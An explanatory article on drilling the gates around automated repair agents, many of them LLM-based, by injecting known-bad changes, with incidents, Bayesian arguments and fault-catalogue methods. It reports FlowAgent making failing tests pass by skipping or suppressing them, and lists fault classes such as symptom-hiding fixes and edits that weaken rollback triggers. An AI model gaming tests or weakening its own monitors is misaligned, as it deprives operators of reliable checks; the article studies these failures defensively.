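# Testing automated repair systems by injecting faulty changes

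## How automated repair works and where its safeguards sit

Automated remediation software detects a fault in a running system and changes the system to fix it, without waiting for a person. The simplest kind restarts a server that has stopped responding. More complex kinds edit configuration, undo a recent software release or patch the code. The component that decides on the fix and writes it is called the repair agent. Repair agents used to be scripts, but increasingly they are large language models that can call programs, known as tools, to read logs, run commands and edit files.

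A repair is itself a change to a live system, and a bad one can do more harm than the original fault. Operators therefore put gates, automatic decision points that can stop or reverse a change, around the repair agent. Some gates are pre-release checks, which accept or reject a proposed change before it reaches the live system. Others act after release by starting a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier known-good state. A rollback trigger is the measured condition that automatically starts a rollback, such as an error rate above 1%. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*, guidance for teams that run software on Amazon's cloud, recommends this arrangement, with the rollback conditions set in advance.

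A gate that almost never has to act may be broken without anyone knowing until it is needed. Engineers look for such dormant failures in safeguards by running drills, which are planned exercises where they give the repair system known-bad changes or staged incidents and record what the safeguards do.

### A checkout service as the example

An online shop's checkout service might handle 1,000 requests a second, of which 0.1%, or one a second, fail on a normal day. Its repair agent is allowed to restart servers, edit configuration and submit code patches. Every change first goes through a canary release, in which it gets a small share of live traffic and the operator compares the result with the unchanged version. Here, the change gets 5% of the traffic for ten minutes while the other 95% stays on the unchanged version. For a restart, this means restarting only the servers that carry that 5%.

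Five percent of the traffic is 50 requests a second, or 30,000 over the ten minutes, and about 30 of those would fail even without a faulty change. If the change breaks checkout completely and no gate reacts, all 30,000 will fail. If the same change were on every server, 600,000 requests would fail in those ten minutes.

The blast radius of a bad change is the users, data and systems it can affect before something stops it. Here the canary limits the change to 5% of traffic, which cuts the blast radius by a factor of twenty, but only for damage proportional to traffic. If a patch writes wrong totals into the shared orders database, the damage spreads beyond that 5%, because every other server reads from the same database.

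### The repair loop

The loop has eight steps. For the checkout service they look like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Safeguard at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Error rates, response times, logs | An incident with a start time and a severity | Alert thresholds |
| Diagnose | The incident, recent changes, more logs | A suspected cause with evidence | Read-only access; the option to stop and ask |
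| Propose | The suspected cause | One concrete change: a command, a configuration edit or a patch | Limits on permitted commands and files |
| Check | The proposed change | Accept or reject | Pre-release checks, sometimes a person's approval |
| Release to 5% | The accepted change | A canary serving live customers | The cap on traffic; a saved copy of the old state |
| Watch | Measurements from the canary and from the other servers | A verdict after ten minutes, or sooner | The rollback trigger |
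| Keep or roll back | The verdict | The change on all servers, or the old state back in place | Health checks on the result |
| Alert a person | A failed step, a timeout, an unfamiliar incident | A page to the engineer on call, with the evidence | The paging system and its time limits |

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example that fits this shop well. A new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while trying to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries the slow calls, which adds load until response times exceed the service's target. Detection picks up the slow checkout, and diagnosis then has to trace it to the payment service's release.

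One possible repair is to restart a server, which empties the cache and lowers response times for a while but leaves the fault in place. Another is to roll back the release, which removes the fault, though Zhao and colleagues count the recovery as complete only once response times and the queues of waiting work are back to an acceptable state. The restart could well pass a ten-minute canary test if the cache takes longer than that to refill.

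In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still prone to confuse correlation with causation when diagnosing a fault. Later steps in the repair loop may not catch that mistake, because a pre-release check examines the change and usually does not test the diagnosis behind it.

The repair agent needs the option of leaving the system alone. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) treats abstaining, gathering more evidence and calling a person as equal alternatives to executing a repair. It argues for this on the basis of the harm a wrong repair can do. Restarting a server that holds unfinished transactions can corrupt them, and rolling back a healthy server takes away capacity just as demand climbs.

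In the next two steps, the agent proposes actions and the surrounding system decides which to permit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) makes this division explicit and sorts the permitted actions into low-risk ones, which have a well-tested way to undo them, and high-risk ones, such as changes to a database's structure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents a stricter design, GuardedAct, which treats every AI-generated repair as untrusted code. GuardedAct runs the repair in a working copy of the live system and predicts its blast radius. Before the repair can affect production, a gate compares the system's confidence in a rollback with a threshold that operators can tune.

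Once the change is live, the gates depend on measurement. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for a large cloud network that saves each device's configuration before changing it. After the repair, a separate verification agent runs health checks chosen for that type of incident, watches for a set period, and triggers a rollback if the checks fail. The separation matters because the part that made the change has only weak evidence of success. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful reply from the interface that carried out the command does not show that the service recovered. In the shop, the configuration could be saved while customers still cannot pay. Deciding how many extra failures on the canary should count as a real difference is a statistical question.

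Alerting a person comes last in the table, but any step can trigger it. Malik's system calls someone when an agent fails to respond in time or when the predicted blast radius of a repair exceeds a limit. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) worries about a case that such rules may not cover, in which the agent tries a repair, makes things worse, tries again, and only then pages somebody. The engineer who answers must then understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent did to it.

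### Fixed scripts and agents that write new changes

A fixed script runs the same action whenever its condition holds. Aribe and Oracion (2026), in *When web apps heal themselves*, built a repair system that relies mostly on predefined actions. Its rule engine matches a fault to a recovery strategy, and the system then restarts a service, rolls back code or clears a cache. A fixed script can still do damage by acting at the wrong moment, but an engineer can list every change it can make and test each one against the gates.

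An AI repair agent works without that list. Microsoft presents this as a selling point in its documentation for Azure SRE Agent, a commercial repair agent for the Azure cloud. The same symptom might lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on what the agent finds. The agent can run any Azure command-line command that its permissions allow, except for a few that Microsoft blocks, such as deletions and anything involving the store of passwords and keys.

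Code patches widen the range much further, because a bad patch can defeat the gate itself. The best evidence comes from a related task, repairing failing tests before developers submit their code. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google system that does this and so never touches a live fault. It posted fixes on 295,508 code changes, of which developers opened 65,069 and applied 28,554. Every posted fix made the failing tests pass, but some did so by marking the test to be skipped or by wrapping it in an error handler that suppressed the failure. Ziftci and colleagues say this happened despite clear instructions in the agent's prompt, and they are adding a further check against it. A gate that checks only whether the tests pass would accept such a patch, which a restart script could never produce.

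Some designs use both fixed rules and an AI agent. The design in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sends known failures to the rules and reserves the agent for incidents that need diagnosis in context. This reduces the number of novel changes, but the agent's changes then arrive mainly during unfamiliar incidents, where the gates have the least history to use.

### Repair agents in use

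In published research, these agents still have little freedom to act. Zhao and colleagues searched the literature through August 2026 and audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two was supported by a controlled comparison from production.

Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which a person approves each change to the infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but a new incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, so a team may believe it has an approval step that nobody switched on. Permissions are a separate safeguard, because the agent starts with read-only access and someone has to grant it more. Anyone evaluating such a set-up should check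 both the mode and the permissions.

Amazon's counterpart, AWS DevOps Agent, had read-only access until an update on August 25, 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026). AWS has also published a sample pipeline that takes an incident from alarm to code patch, though it is a demonstration and not a record of live use. An alarm starts the investigation, DevOps Agent produces a plan, and a coding agent called Kiro CLI writes the patch. Automatic checks then cover how many files changed, whether any of them are off limits, and whether the syntax is valid. If the patch passes, a developer reviews it, and approval starts the deployment.

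Those automatic checks examine only the form of the patch. If the coding agent cuts the checkout service's payment timeout from 30 seconds to 3, the patch passes them all because it changes one permitted file and its syntax is valid. Only the developer who reads the patch judges whether the change is good.

Malik, of Microsoft Azure Networking, reports the most ambitious results: agents in production resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories on their own and take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, with no harm that customers could see. These are the operator's own figures, given as percentages without the underlying counts. They also don't include how many bad changes the gates had to stop, so the clean record could be due to good gates or just to good repairs.

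### Where a drill can intervene

A tester can settle that question by replacing the repair agent's output with an injected fault, a known-bad change that enters the pipeline where a real proposal would. In the AWS sample, that place is after Kiro CLI finishes and before the file and syntax checks run. In the shop, the injected fault might be the three-second payment timeout. The later stages then have to handle the fault, and the tester doesn't have to wait for the agent to make a mistake. If the safeguard under test does not act, the result is a miss. This drill also needs harmless controls, which are good or neutral changes mixed with the bad ones, because a gate that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

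Injecting at that point leaves detection and diagnosis untested. To test them, the tester stages an incident, signal or alert (a planted event) at the input of the loop. Aribe and Oracion did this with Gremlin and Chaos Monkey, tools that cause failures on purpose. They created 20 kinds of fault, including crashed services and lost database connections, and their system recovered in 93.2% of cases. The test ran on a single machine, so it is weak evidence of how a large distributed service would perform. Even at a larger scale, it would be weak evidence of how well gates work, because if the repair agent answers a planted event with a good repair, the gates have nothing bad to stop and the drill succeeds without testing them.

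The remaining option is to disable a safeguard and see whether anyone notices. The tester might switch off the checkout service's rollback trigger, or remove the list of protected files from the AWS pipeline, then measure how long it takes before an alert fires or an engineer asks about it. This tests directly for dormant failures, but unlike the other options, it leaves the live system exposed while it runs. The tester therefore keeps bad changes out of the pipeline during the test and has someone ready to roll back by hand.

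## Why a safeguard that has never fired is weak evidence

Suppose the checkout service's rollback trigger has not fired all year. Perhaps no bad change reached the canary. But the trigger's log would be just as empty if it were reading the wrong error counter or had lost its permission to start a rollback. Since even a working safeguard doesn't fire when there are no bad changes to catch, a year without a rollback is very weak evidence that the trigger works.

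### What a quiet year is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Say an engineer is 80% confident that an alarm works and puts the chance of a real fault during the year at 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a working alarm always fires on a real fault, that a broken one never fires, and that the engineer has no other way to learn whether a fault occurred. A working alarm then has a 90% chance of staying silent all year, and a broken one has a 100% chance. After a silent year:

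P(works) = (0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 1.00) = 0.72 / 0.92 ≈ 78%

The quiet year slightly lowers the engineer's confidence that the alarm works, because a working alarm had some chance of firing and a broken one had none. Ten quiet years in a row would lower it to 58%.

In practice, few faults go unnoticed for that long, because customers complain. If a fault occurred and the alarm stayed silent, the alarm is broken. If the engineer knows from other evidence that no fault occurred, the silence leaves their confidence in the alarm at 80%. It could raise that confidence only if broken alarms tended to go off by themselves.

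Now suppose the engineer plants an event and the alarm fires. Drills go wrong too, so give a working alarm a 95% chance of firing and a broken one a 2% chance of firing by coincidence. Starting again from 80%:

P(works) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.02) = 0.760 / 0.764 ≈ 99.5%

If the alarm had not gone off in the drill, the figure would have dropped to about 17%. The engineer learns far more from either result than from the quiet year.

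The engineer's confidence after a passed drill depends much more on the 2% than on the starting figure of 80%. An engineer who began at 50% would still reach 98% after one successful drill. But suppose the tester sends a test message straight to the pager and skips the part of the alarm that measures errors. If about half of all broken alarms are broken in that part, roughly half of broken alarms will pass the drill, and a pass will raise the engineer's confidence only from 80% to 88%.

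### Where the practice came from

Programmers have long applied the same reasoning to their own tests. In test-driven development, which Kent Beck popularized in the early 2000s, the programmer writes a test before the code and watches it fail. If the test passes when the code doesn't exist yet, it isn't testing anything. *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, opens with the motto "If you haven't tried it, assume it's broken." It extends the rule to bugs. Engineers turn each reported bug into a test, which should fail until somebody fixes the bug. The chapter also explains that if a test relies on a library that nobody tests, an unrelated change can later make the test pass whatever faults the code contains.

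Hardware engineers began injecting faults deliberately and independently. In 1990 Jean Arlat and colleagues described a method of forcing false signals onto the pins of integrated circuits to test whether fault-tolerant computers, including one for railway signalling, would detect the error and recover.

Internet companies later did this to whole services. In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, an Amazon engineer and trained firefighter, started GameDay exercises, in which the company deliberately caused large failures and had staff respond. Google has run company-wide disaster tests, known as DiRT, since 2006. Around 2010 Netflix built Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen live servers during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss.

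In 2016 a bug in a Google caching system took YouTube down worldwide for fifteen minutes. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, recounts that engineers tried a risky load-shedding process they hadn't rehearsed, which drops some requests so that the rest can get through. It didn't fix the outage and set off a cascading failure. The paper recommends fully testing recovery mechanisms before an emergency, to check that they work and that people know how to use them.

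Most of these exercises remove a working part of a system to test whether the rest can run without it. They don't test whether a gate would stop an injected fault. Several well-documented failures show how gates and alarms can themselves fail.

### The alarm software in the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread across the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the number of people affected at about 50 million. In its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, it traced part of the trouble to the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

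FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm and made a log entry whenever a line tripped or a voltage went outside its limits. Shortly after 14:14, that software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the control room, though the rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings. The Task Force noted that an operator can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy had not done so.

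For over an hour, nobody in the control room realized that the alarms had stopped working. At 14:32 a neighboring utility called about a line that had briefly tripped, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the information. The computer support staff knew something was wrong, because the server hosting the alarms had failed at 14:41. Its backup took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and because the startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room to check them. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and went out of service.

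The cause of the stall was a race condition, a bug that appears only when parts of a program act at just the wrong moment relative to each other. Unum, of the manufacturer GE Energy, told The Register (2004) that the company had over three million hours of live operation "in which nothing had ever exercised that bug". He meant this as a defense, but those hours show only that the bug was rare, not how the alarms would behave when it was triggered. According to a news article copied to the Interesting People mailing list, GE's engineers needed about eight weeks to find the bug, and they reproduced it only by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

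FirstEnergy's spokesman made a similar point to GE's, saying in Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* that the fault "had never evidenced itself until that day". But FirstEnergy staff told the Task Force that the alarm software had failed before, though not in this way. Those earlier failures were a reason to watch the alarms more closely, even if this fault had not appeared before.

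A drill in July would probably have missed the bug, which needed rare timing. But a small planted event every ten minutes would have exposed the stalled software by about 14:25, forty minutes before the first of those three lines failed. It is harder to judge how much of the blackout the operators could then have prevented. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the investigation by the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organizations, including the failure to trim the trees, and explicitly not to the alarm software.

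### Facebook's audit tool

Facebook's audit tool examined maintenance commands and was supposed to stop dangerous ones, the same job a pre-release check does for a repair agent. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins the company's data centers. The command disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug in the audit tool had kept it from stopping the command.

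A safeguard then made the outage worse, even though it worked as designed. Facebook's name servers, which let the rest of the internet find its addresses, stop advertising themselves when they cannot reach the data centers, because that normally indicates a bad connection. When the backbone went down, the name servers stopped advertising themselves, and nobody outside could reach Facebook. The engineers also lost many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. They had to travel to the data centers, where physical security slowed them down further. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022).

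This may not have been a dormant failure in the strict sense, because Facebook's account leaves out how long the bug had existed and whether the tool had ever stopped a similar command. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a company spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add. The obvious drill is to give the audit tool a command known to cut the backbone, with the execution step switched off, and see whether the tool refuses it.

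### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites. Its firewall has a kill switch that lets engineers quickly turn off a rule that is causing problems. Unlike a safeguard that has never fired, this switch had been used in several earlier incidents and had a written procedure (Cloudflare, 2025).

On December 5, 2025, the company was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall holds in memory, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so engineers turned off its test rules by using the kill switch on the rule that launched them. That was an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules, and nobody had ever used the kill switch on that type. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's missing results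 and returned an error.

Websites that used Cloudflare's managed rules on its older proxy software began returning errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves, and the outage lasted around 25 minutes. The engineers had sent the change through a configuration system that has no gradual rollout, so it reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare described the bug as straightforward and said it had gone undetected for many years.

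Cloudflare's kill switch had been used many times, but never on an "execute" rule. Past firings are evidence only about the kind of input that caused them. This matters a good deal for repair agents that write new changes, because a rollback trigger may have reversed twenty bad configuration edits but never a code patch. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary by an admirer of kill switches, adds that every reliability feature brings complexity, which can create unforeseen failures.

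### An AI development loop with a broken memory

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents try out a software product as a customer would, report what breaks, write fixes and merge them after other AI models have reviewed them. The system works on code in test environments, not on live faults, but its gates resemble those around a repair agent. One gate refuses a change without another review if the reviewers have already rejected it and nobody has edited it since.

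During a batch of eight rounds, the loop found that a script behind this memory used an undefined variable. Roy lists the effect as "Gate rejection memory completely non-functional". The fault was easy to overlook because reviewers could still reject changes, even though the gate had no record of the rejections.

Roy reports no bad change that was accepted as a result, so the only known harm is wasted reviews. But repeated reviews could have let a bad change through, because a language model's verdict on the same change can vary from one review to the next. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a particular bad change 5% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, that change has a 40% chance of being accepted at least once in ten reviews, even if nobody edits it.

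Another fault in the same project bears on Roy's main results. In one of the two products, the environment where the loop ran its demonstration tests lacked an access key, so those tests could not detect faults for about twenty rounds between rounds 53 and 74. Roy presents a streak of sixteen rounds without a new bug, from round 55 to round 70, as a sign that the product had matured, but the whole streak fell within that period. The bug count came from a different step, where an agent tries out the product, so the missing key may not explain the streak. The missing key is a bigger problem for Roy's headline figure of zero regressions, which counts only what the regression tests detected and includes those twenty rounds.

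In the other product, the loop tested its quality gate directly by feeding it known-bad inputs alongside the real ones. Without these planted inputs, Roy would have had no catch rate to improve. For more than 70 rounds, the gate caught only 33% of the inputs that were true but out of date or trivial. Review by language models gave erratic results, and the catch rate reached 100% only after the loop added fixed rules. There were just five such inputs, so the rules may work less well on stale data in general.

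### How often untested error handling is to blame

A few cases picked because they went wrong can't show how common the problem is. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, including the Cassandra database and the Hadoop file system. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access.

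Yuan and colleagues found that in 92% of the catastrophic failures they studied, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Some of the error handlers were empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish them later. Error-handling code is a safeguard that seldom runs, and programmers seldom test it. The researchers judged that simple tests of this code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

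The sample contains only failures, so it shows what share of catastrophes involve bad error handling but not what share of error handlers are bad. An engineer therefore can't use it to derive the 20% chance of a broken alarm used in the earlier calculation. But it does suggest testing error handlers first, because the tests are simple and so many of the worst outages involved this code.

### Proving a safeguard correct instead

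Some engineers would rather build a safeguard that cannot fail than keep testing one that might. Cloudflare's outage partly supports this view. The company pointed out that this sort of error is prevented by programming languages with strong type systems, which check, before a program runs, what kind of value each variable can hold. Its newer proxy, written in one such language, Rust, handled the same change without trouble. For this class of bug, a proof is better than a test because it covers every input, including those no tester would think to try.

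But a proof applies to particular code under stated assumptions, and operators run that code inside a larger system. Cloudflare had already written the safe proxy by December 5, but the old one was still serving customers. In the Kitchen Loop, the mistake was in a script around the gate. Even a formally verified checker can let a bad change through if the unverified tools around it fail. *Going Dark*, a fictional retrospective on a blackout in 2038, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it," and builds its plot on a verified protocol that fails.

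A proof and a drill together give stronger evidence than either alone. Suppose the proof raises the engineer's confidence that the installed safeguard works from 80% to 98%, leaving a one in fifty chance that it is broken. If a working safeguard passes the drill 95% of the time and a broken one passes 2% of the time, a successful drill cuts that chance to about one in 2,300.

### The harm a drill can do

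Drills can cause the outages they are meant to prevent. If Cloudflare had tested its kill switch on an "execute" rule through the same configuration system, the test would have taken down the same 28% of traffic.

However, if the team skips the drill, the safeguard's first use will come at a time nobody chose, often during an emergency, as happened with YouTube's load shedding. In a drill, the team can pick a quiet hour, limit the change to a few servers and have someone ready to reverse it. Walcer and colleagues also found that testing recovery mechanisms makes some of them less risky to use.

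In a rough estimate for the checkout service, a drill that exposes 1% of traffic to a bad change for one minute causes at most 600 failed requests. If the rollback trigger is broken and a real bad change runs on every server for 25 minutes, 1.5 million requests fail. With a 20% chance that the trigger is broken and a 10% chance of such a change during the year, the expected loss is 2% of that, or 30,000 requests. The drill causes far fewer failures than this, so it is worth running, provided that somebody repairs the trigger if it fails the drill.

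The comparison doesn't cover damage to the shared orders database, which could be far worse than 600 failed requests, so a tester should use a copy of the database for drills that risk such damage.

### Staged faults and real events

A staged fault is usually tidier than a real one. Facebook had long run "storm" drills that took a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of its global backbone, which happened in October 2021.

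The storm drills still helped. Once the backbone was back, the engineers had to restore services gradually. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered anything from electrical systems to caches. The engineers had practiced bringing services back under increasing load in the drills, and this time they did it without another system-wide failure. The practice carried over because restarting after a global outage is much the same as restarting after a regional one.

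A tester should ask which parts of the safeguard the drill will exercise, and whether a real event would go through the same parts. The answer will always leave out faults that nobody foresaw, however many drills the team runs. But a drill doesn't have to look like a real event to find a real bug. GE's engineers put artificial delays into the alarm software and exposed a fault that three million hours of real operation had not revealed.

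## Choosing the faulty changes to inject

Testers keep the known-bad changes for their drills in a fault catalogue. Before injecting each one, they should write down which gate ought to stop it and which signal that gate will react to. This is easy for a patch that doesn't compile, because the build step should reject it on the compiler's error. For a patch that charges some customers twice, the team may be unable to name any gate that would stop it. If so, they have found a gap in their checks without injecting anything.

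Writing down the signal also helps the tester recognize a lucky catch. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs. It used 114 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty design for the same specification, and showed a model only one design at a time. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. A tester who recorded only the verdicts would have counted all 74% as successful catches.

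Each injected change should contain only one defect. If a patch both breaks the build and edits a forbidden file, the file check may reject it first, which leaves the build step untested.

### The classes of fault

A catalogue for a repair agent should cover at least seven classes. For the checkout service, they might look like this:

| Class | Injected change | Gate that should stop it | Signal |
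|---|---|---|---|
| Broken build | Renames a function but not the code that calls it | Build step | Compiler error |
| Wrong logic that passes the tests | Applies a coupon twice when a customer retries a payment | Code review, or a comparison of orders with payments during the canary | Totals that don't match |
| Bad configuration value | Cuts the payment timeout from 30 seconds to 3 | Rollback trigger on failed payments | More failures on the canary |
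| Slow resource leak | Opens a database connection for each refund and never closes it | Rollback trigger on open connections | A steady rise |
| Change outside the permitted scope | Edits the tax service's configuration as well | Limits on files and commands | A file that isn't on the permitted list |
| Fix that hides the symptom | Reports failed payments as "pending" | Rollback trigger on completed payments | Fewer completed payments, though errors fall |
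| Edit that weakens a test or monitor | Raises the rollback trigger from 1% errors to 20% | List of protected files, or a person's approval | An edit to a protected file |

A fix that hides the symptom improves the metric that many gates use. If failed payments are counted as "pending", for example, the canary's error rate drops and a trigger based on errors does not fire. Google's FlowAgent did something similar when it made failing tests pass by marking them to be skipped.

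A weakened monitor is also easy to overlook, because it may lower the overall pass rate only slightly. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) deliberately broke parts of an AI agent that takes food orders. When they replaced its defense scan with a version that allows everything, the pass rate fell by 63 percentage points on the tests written for the scan, but by only 5 points on the whole test suite. A team that watched only the overall figure could mistake the drop for noise.

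Testers should report results separately for each type of fault, because the same check can catch every fault of one type and miss many of another. In *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), several AI agents edit a shared record, and a fixed program checks each edit before saving it. The researchers injected 200 faults of each type. No malformed or unauthorized edits got into the record, but 43% of false claims did, because they were in the correct format. Pooling the four types of bad edit would give a miss rate of about 11%, which is not close to the rate for any single type.

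Injecting more silent faults than visible ones may be worthwhile. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) altered the answers that AI agents received from their tools and checked whether the agents coped. Averaged over five agent set-ups, the agents passed 86% to 100% of the scenarios for each kind of visible failure, such as a timeout, but only 42% to 52% for each kind of silent fault, such as out-of-date or contradictory data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis.

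### Where the faults come from

The most obvious source is the system's own history. An engineer can replay an old fault by reversing its fix in the current code. Just, Jalali and colleagues did something similar for five Java programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), starting with 1,179 revisions that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of these, 836 compiled, tests could reproduce the fault in 437, and the researchers could separate the fault from unrelated edits in 357. If the same 30% held for the shop, 40 past code faults would yield about a dozen usable entries.

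Replayed faults are real, but they can make the gates look more effective than they are. After an incident, a team usually adds a test or an alert for it, so its gates may now catch that exact fault but still miss similar ones.

Getting faulty changes from mutation testing takes less work. A tool makes many small edits to a program and checks whether the tests detect each one. The edited versions are called mutants. A typical edit changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", or deletes one statement. The tool can produce thousands of mutants and reproduce the same ones for the next drill. But it edits only program code, so it won't produce a bad timeout in a configuration file or a command that the agent isn't allowed to run.

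Engineers can write the faulty changes by hand, but these faults may be unusually subtle. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem to be harder to detect than real ones. A gate's poor score on hand-written faults may therefore understate how well it would do in practice.

A language model can also write the faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that does this for privacy bugs. ACH gives the model a piece of the company's code, the existing tests and the code change from an earlier privacy fault, and the model has to introduce a similar bug. Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) from products including Instagram and WhatsApp. The model wrote 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests.

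In principle, those 9,095 mutants fit the class "wrong logic that passes the tests", but a quarter of them were identical to the original code. The researchers also examined a sample of 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 behaved exactly like the original. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, sometimes describing a bug that wasn't there. ACH used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and a current one may well do better. A tester should still strip the comments and compare the remaining code with the original before counting a mutant as a fault.

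### How well injected faults stand in for real ones

Just and colleagues tested mutants against their 357 real faults. For each fault, they took two versions of the program's test suite, with and without the test that exposed the fault. If adding that test also exposed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the real fault as coupled to the mutant. The idea is that tests strengthened to catch the mutant would tend to catch the real fault too.

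They found such a mutant for 73% of the real faults. Of the other 95, they judged that 32 would need a stronger or new kind of automatic edit. In one of these, a developer had called a method that finds the first dot in a name instead of the last. No obvious kind of edit would have helped with the remaining 63.

Even for the coupled faults, few mutants are informative. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it exposed only two more mutants on average. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant. A high catch rate over thousands of mutants can therefore come largely from mutants that are easy to catch.

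These studies examined tests, and Just and colleagues used only faults that a test could reproduce. The studies support using mutants to check a pre-release test suite, but they provide no evidence about canaries or rollback triggers.

Mutants also seem easier to catch than the mistakes language models make on their own, which matters more for a repair agent. For 42 of his designs, Mahmud had both a mutant and a real bug written by a code-generating model. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mutants. He suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's bug sits in code generated to look right.

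Mahmud's result suggests that the repair agent's own bad patches are another source of faults. The most useful are those that passed every gate and that an engineer later had to undo. Patches that a gate rejected are less useful because that gate can already catch them.

Faults written by a language model can do different kinds of harm from those written by a rule-based tool. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared two language models with a rule-based tool on OpenStack, software for running a private cloud. All three wrote a fault for each of the same 20 functions in the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines. The rule-based tool's faults caused one crash at startup, while the models' faults caused six and five. The rule-based tool's faults also caused seven silent failures, in which the system reported success but the result was unusable, compared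 with two and four for the models. A crash at startup is easy to detect, so a catalogue written entirely by these models would have given an undemanding test.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how realistic a mutant is by checking whether it makes the same tests fail as a real bug does.

The Ochiai coefficient measures how closely a mutant resembles a real bug by comparing the tests that each makes fail. It divides the number of tests that fail on both by the square root of the product of the number that fail on the bug and the number that fail on the mutant. If a real bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three of those tests are the same, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the same tests fail on both. Realism matters most when engineers use the share of injected faults they caught to estimate how many real faults remain,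 because that estimate assumes both kinds are equally hard to find.

### Four validity checks

Before using a fault, the tester should confirm that it does harm, using a measure outside the gate under test. Mahmud's benchmark began with 120 pairs of designs, but in six of them the "faulty" design was as good as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Mahmud removed them, leaving 114.

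For the double coupon, the tester could run the patch on a copy of the service with 1,000 recorded orders and compare the totals with the correct ones. The measure has to be independent because a tester who used the gate's signal would discard every fault that the gate can't detect, and those are the most important faults to include in the drill.

The tester must also confirm that the injection took effect. De Rosa and colleagues recorded which lines of code ran during each test and found that 4 of 43 rule-based faults and 2 of 79 model-written ones never ran. In the shop, this would be like writing a three-second timeout to a file that no server reads. If the tester counted that as a miss, the team might waste days repairing a gate that works.

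In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. They ran each task once without a fault and once with it, then checked that the expected difference appeared. For a fault that makes an agent repeat itself, for example, they required at least three identical calls. When the difference was missing, they repaired the injection and kept the case, so that the benchmark wouldn't contain only cases where the injection worked the first time.

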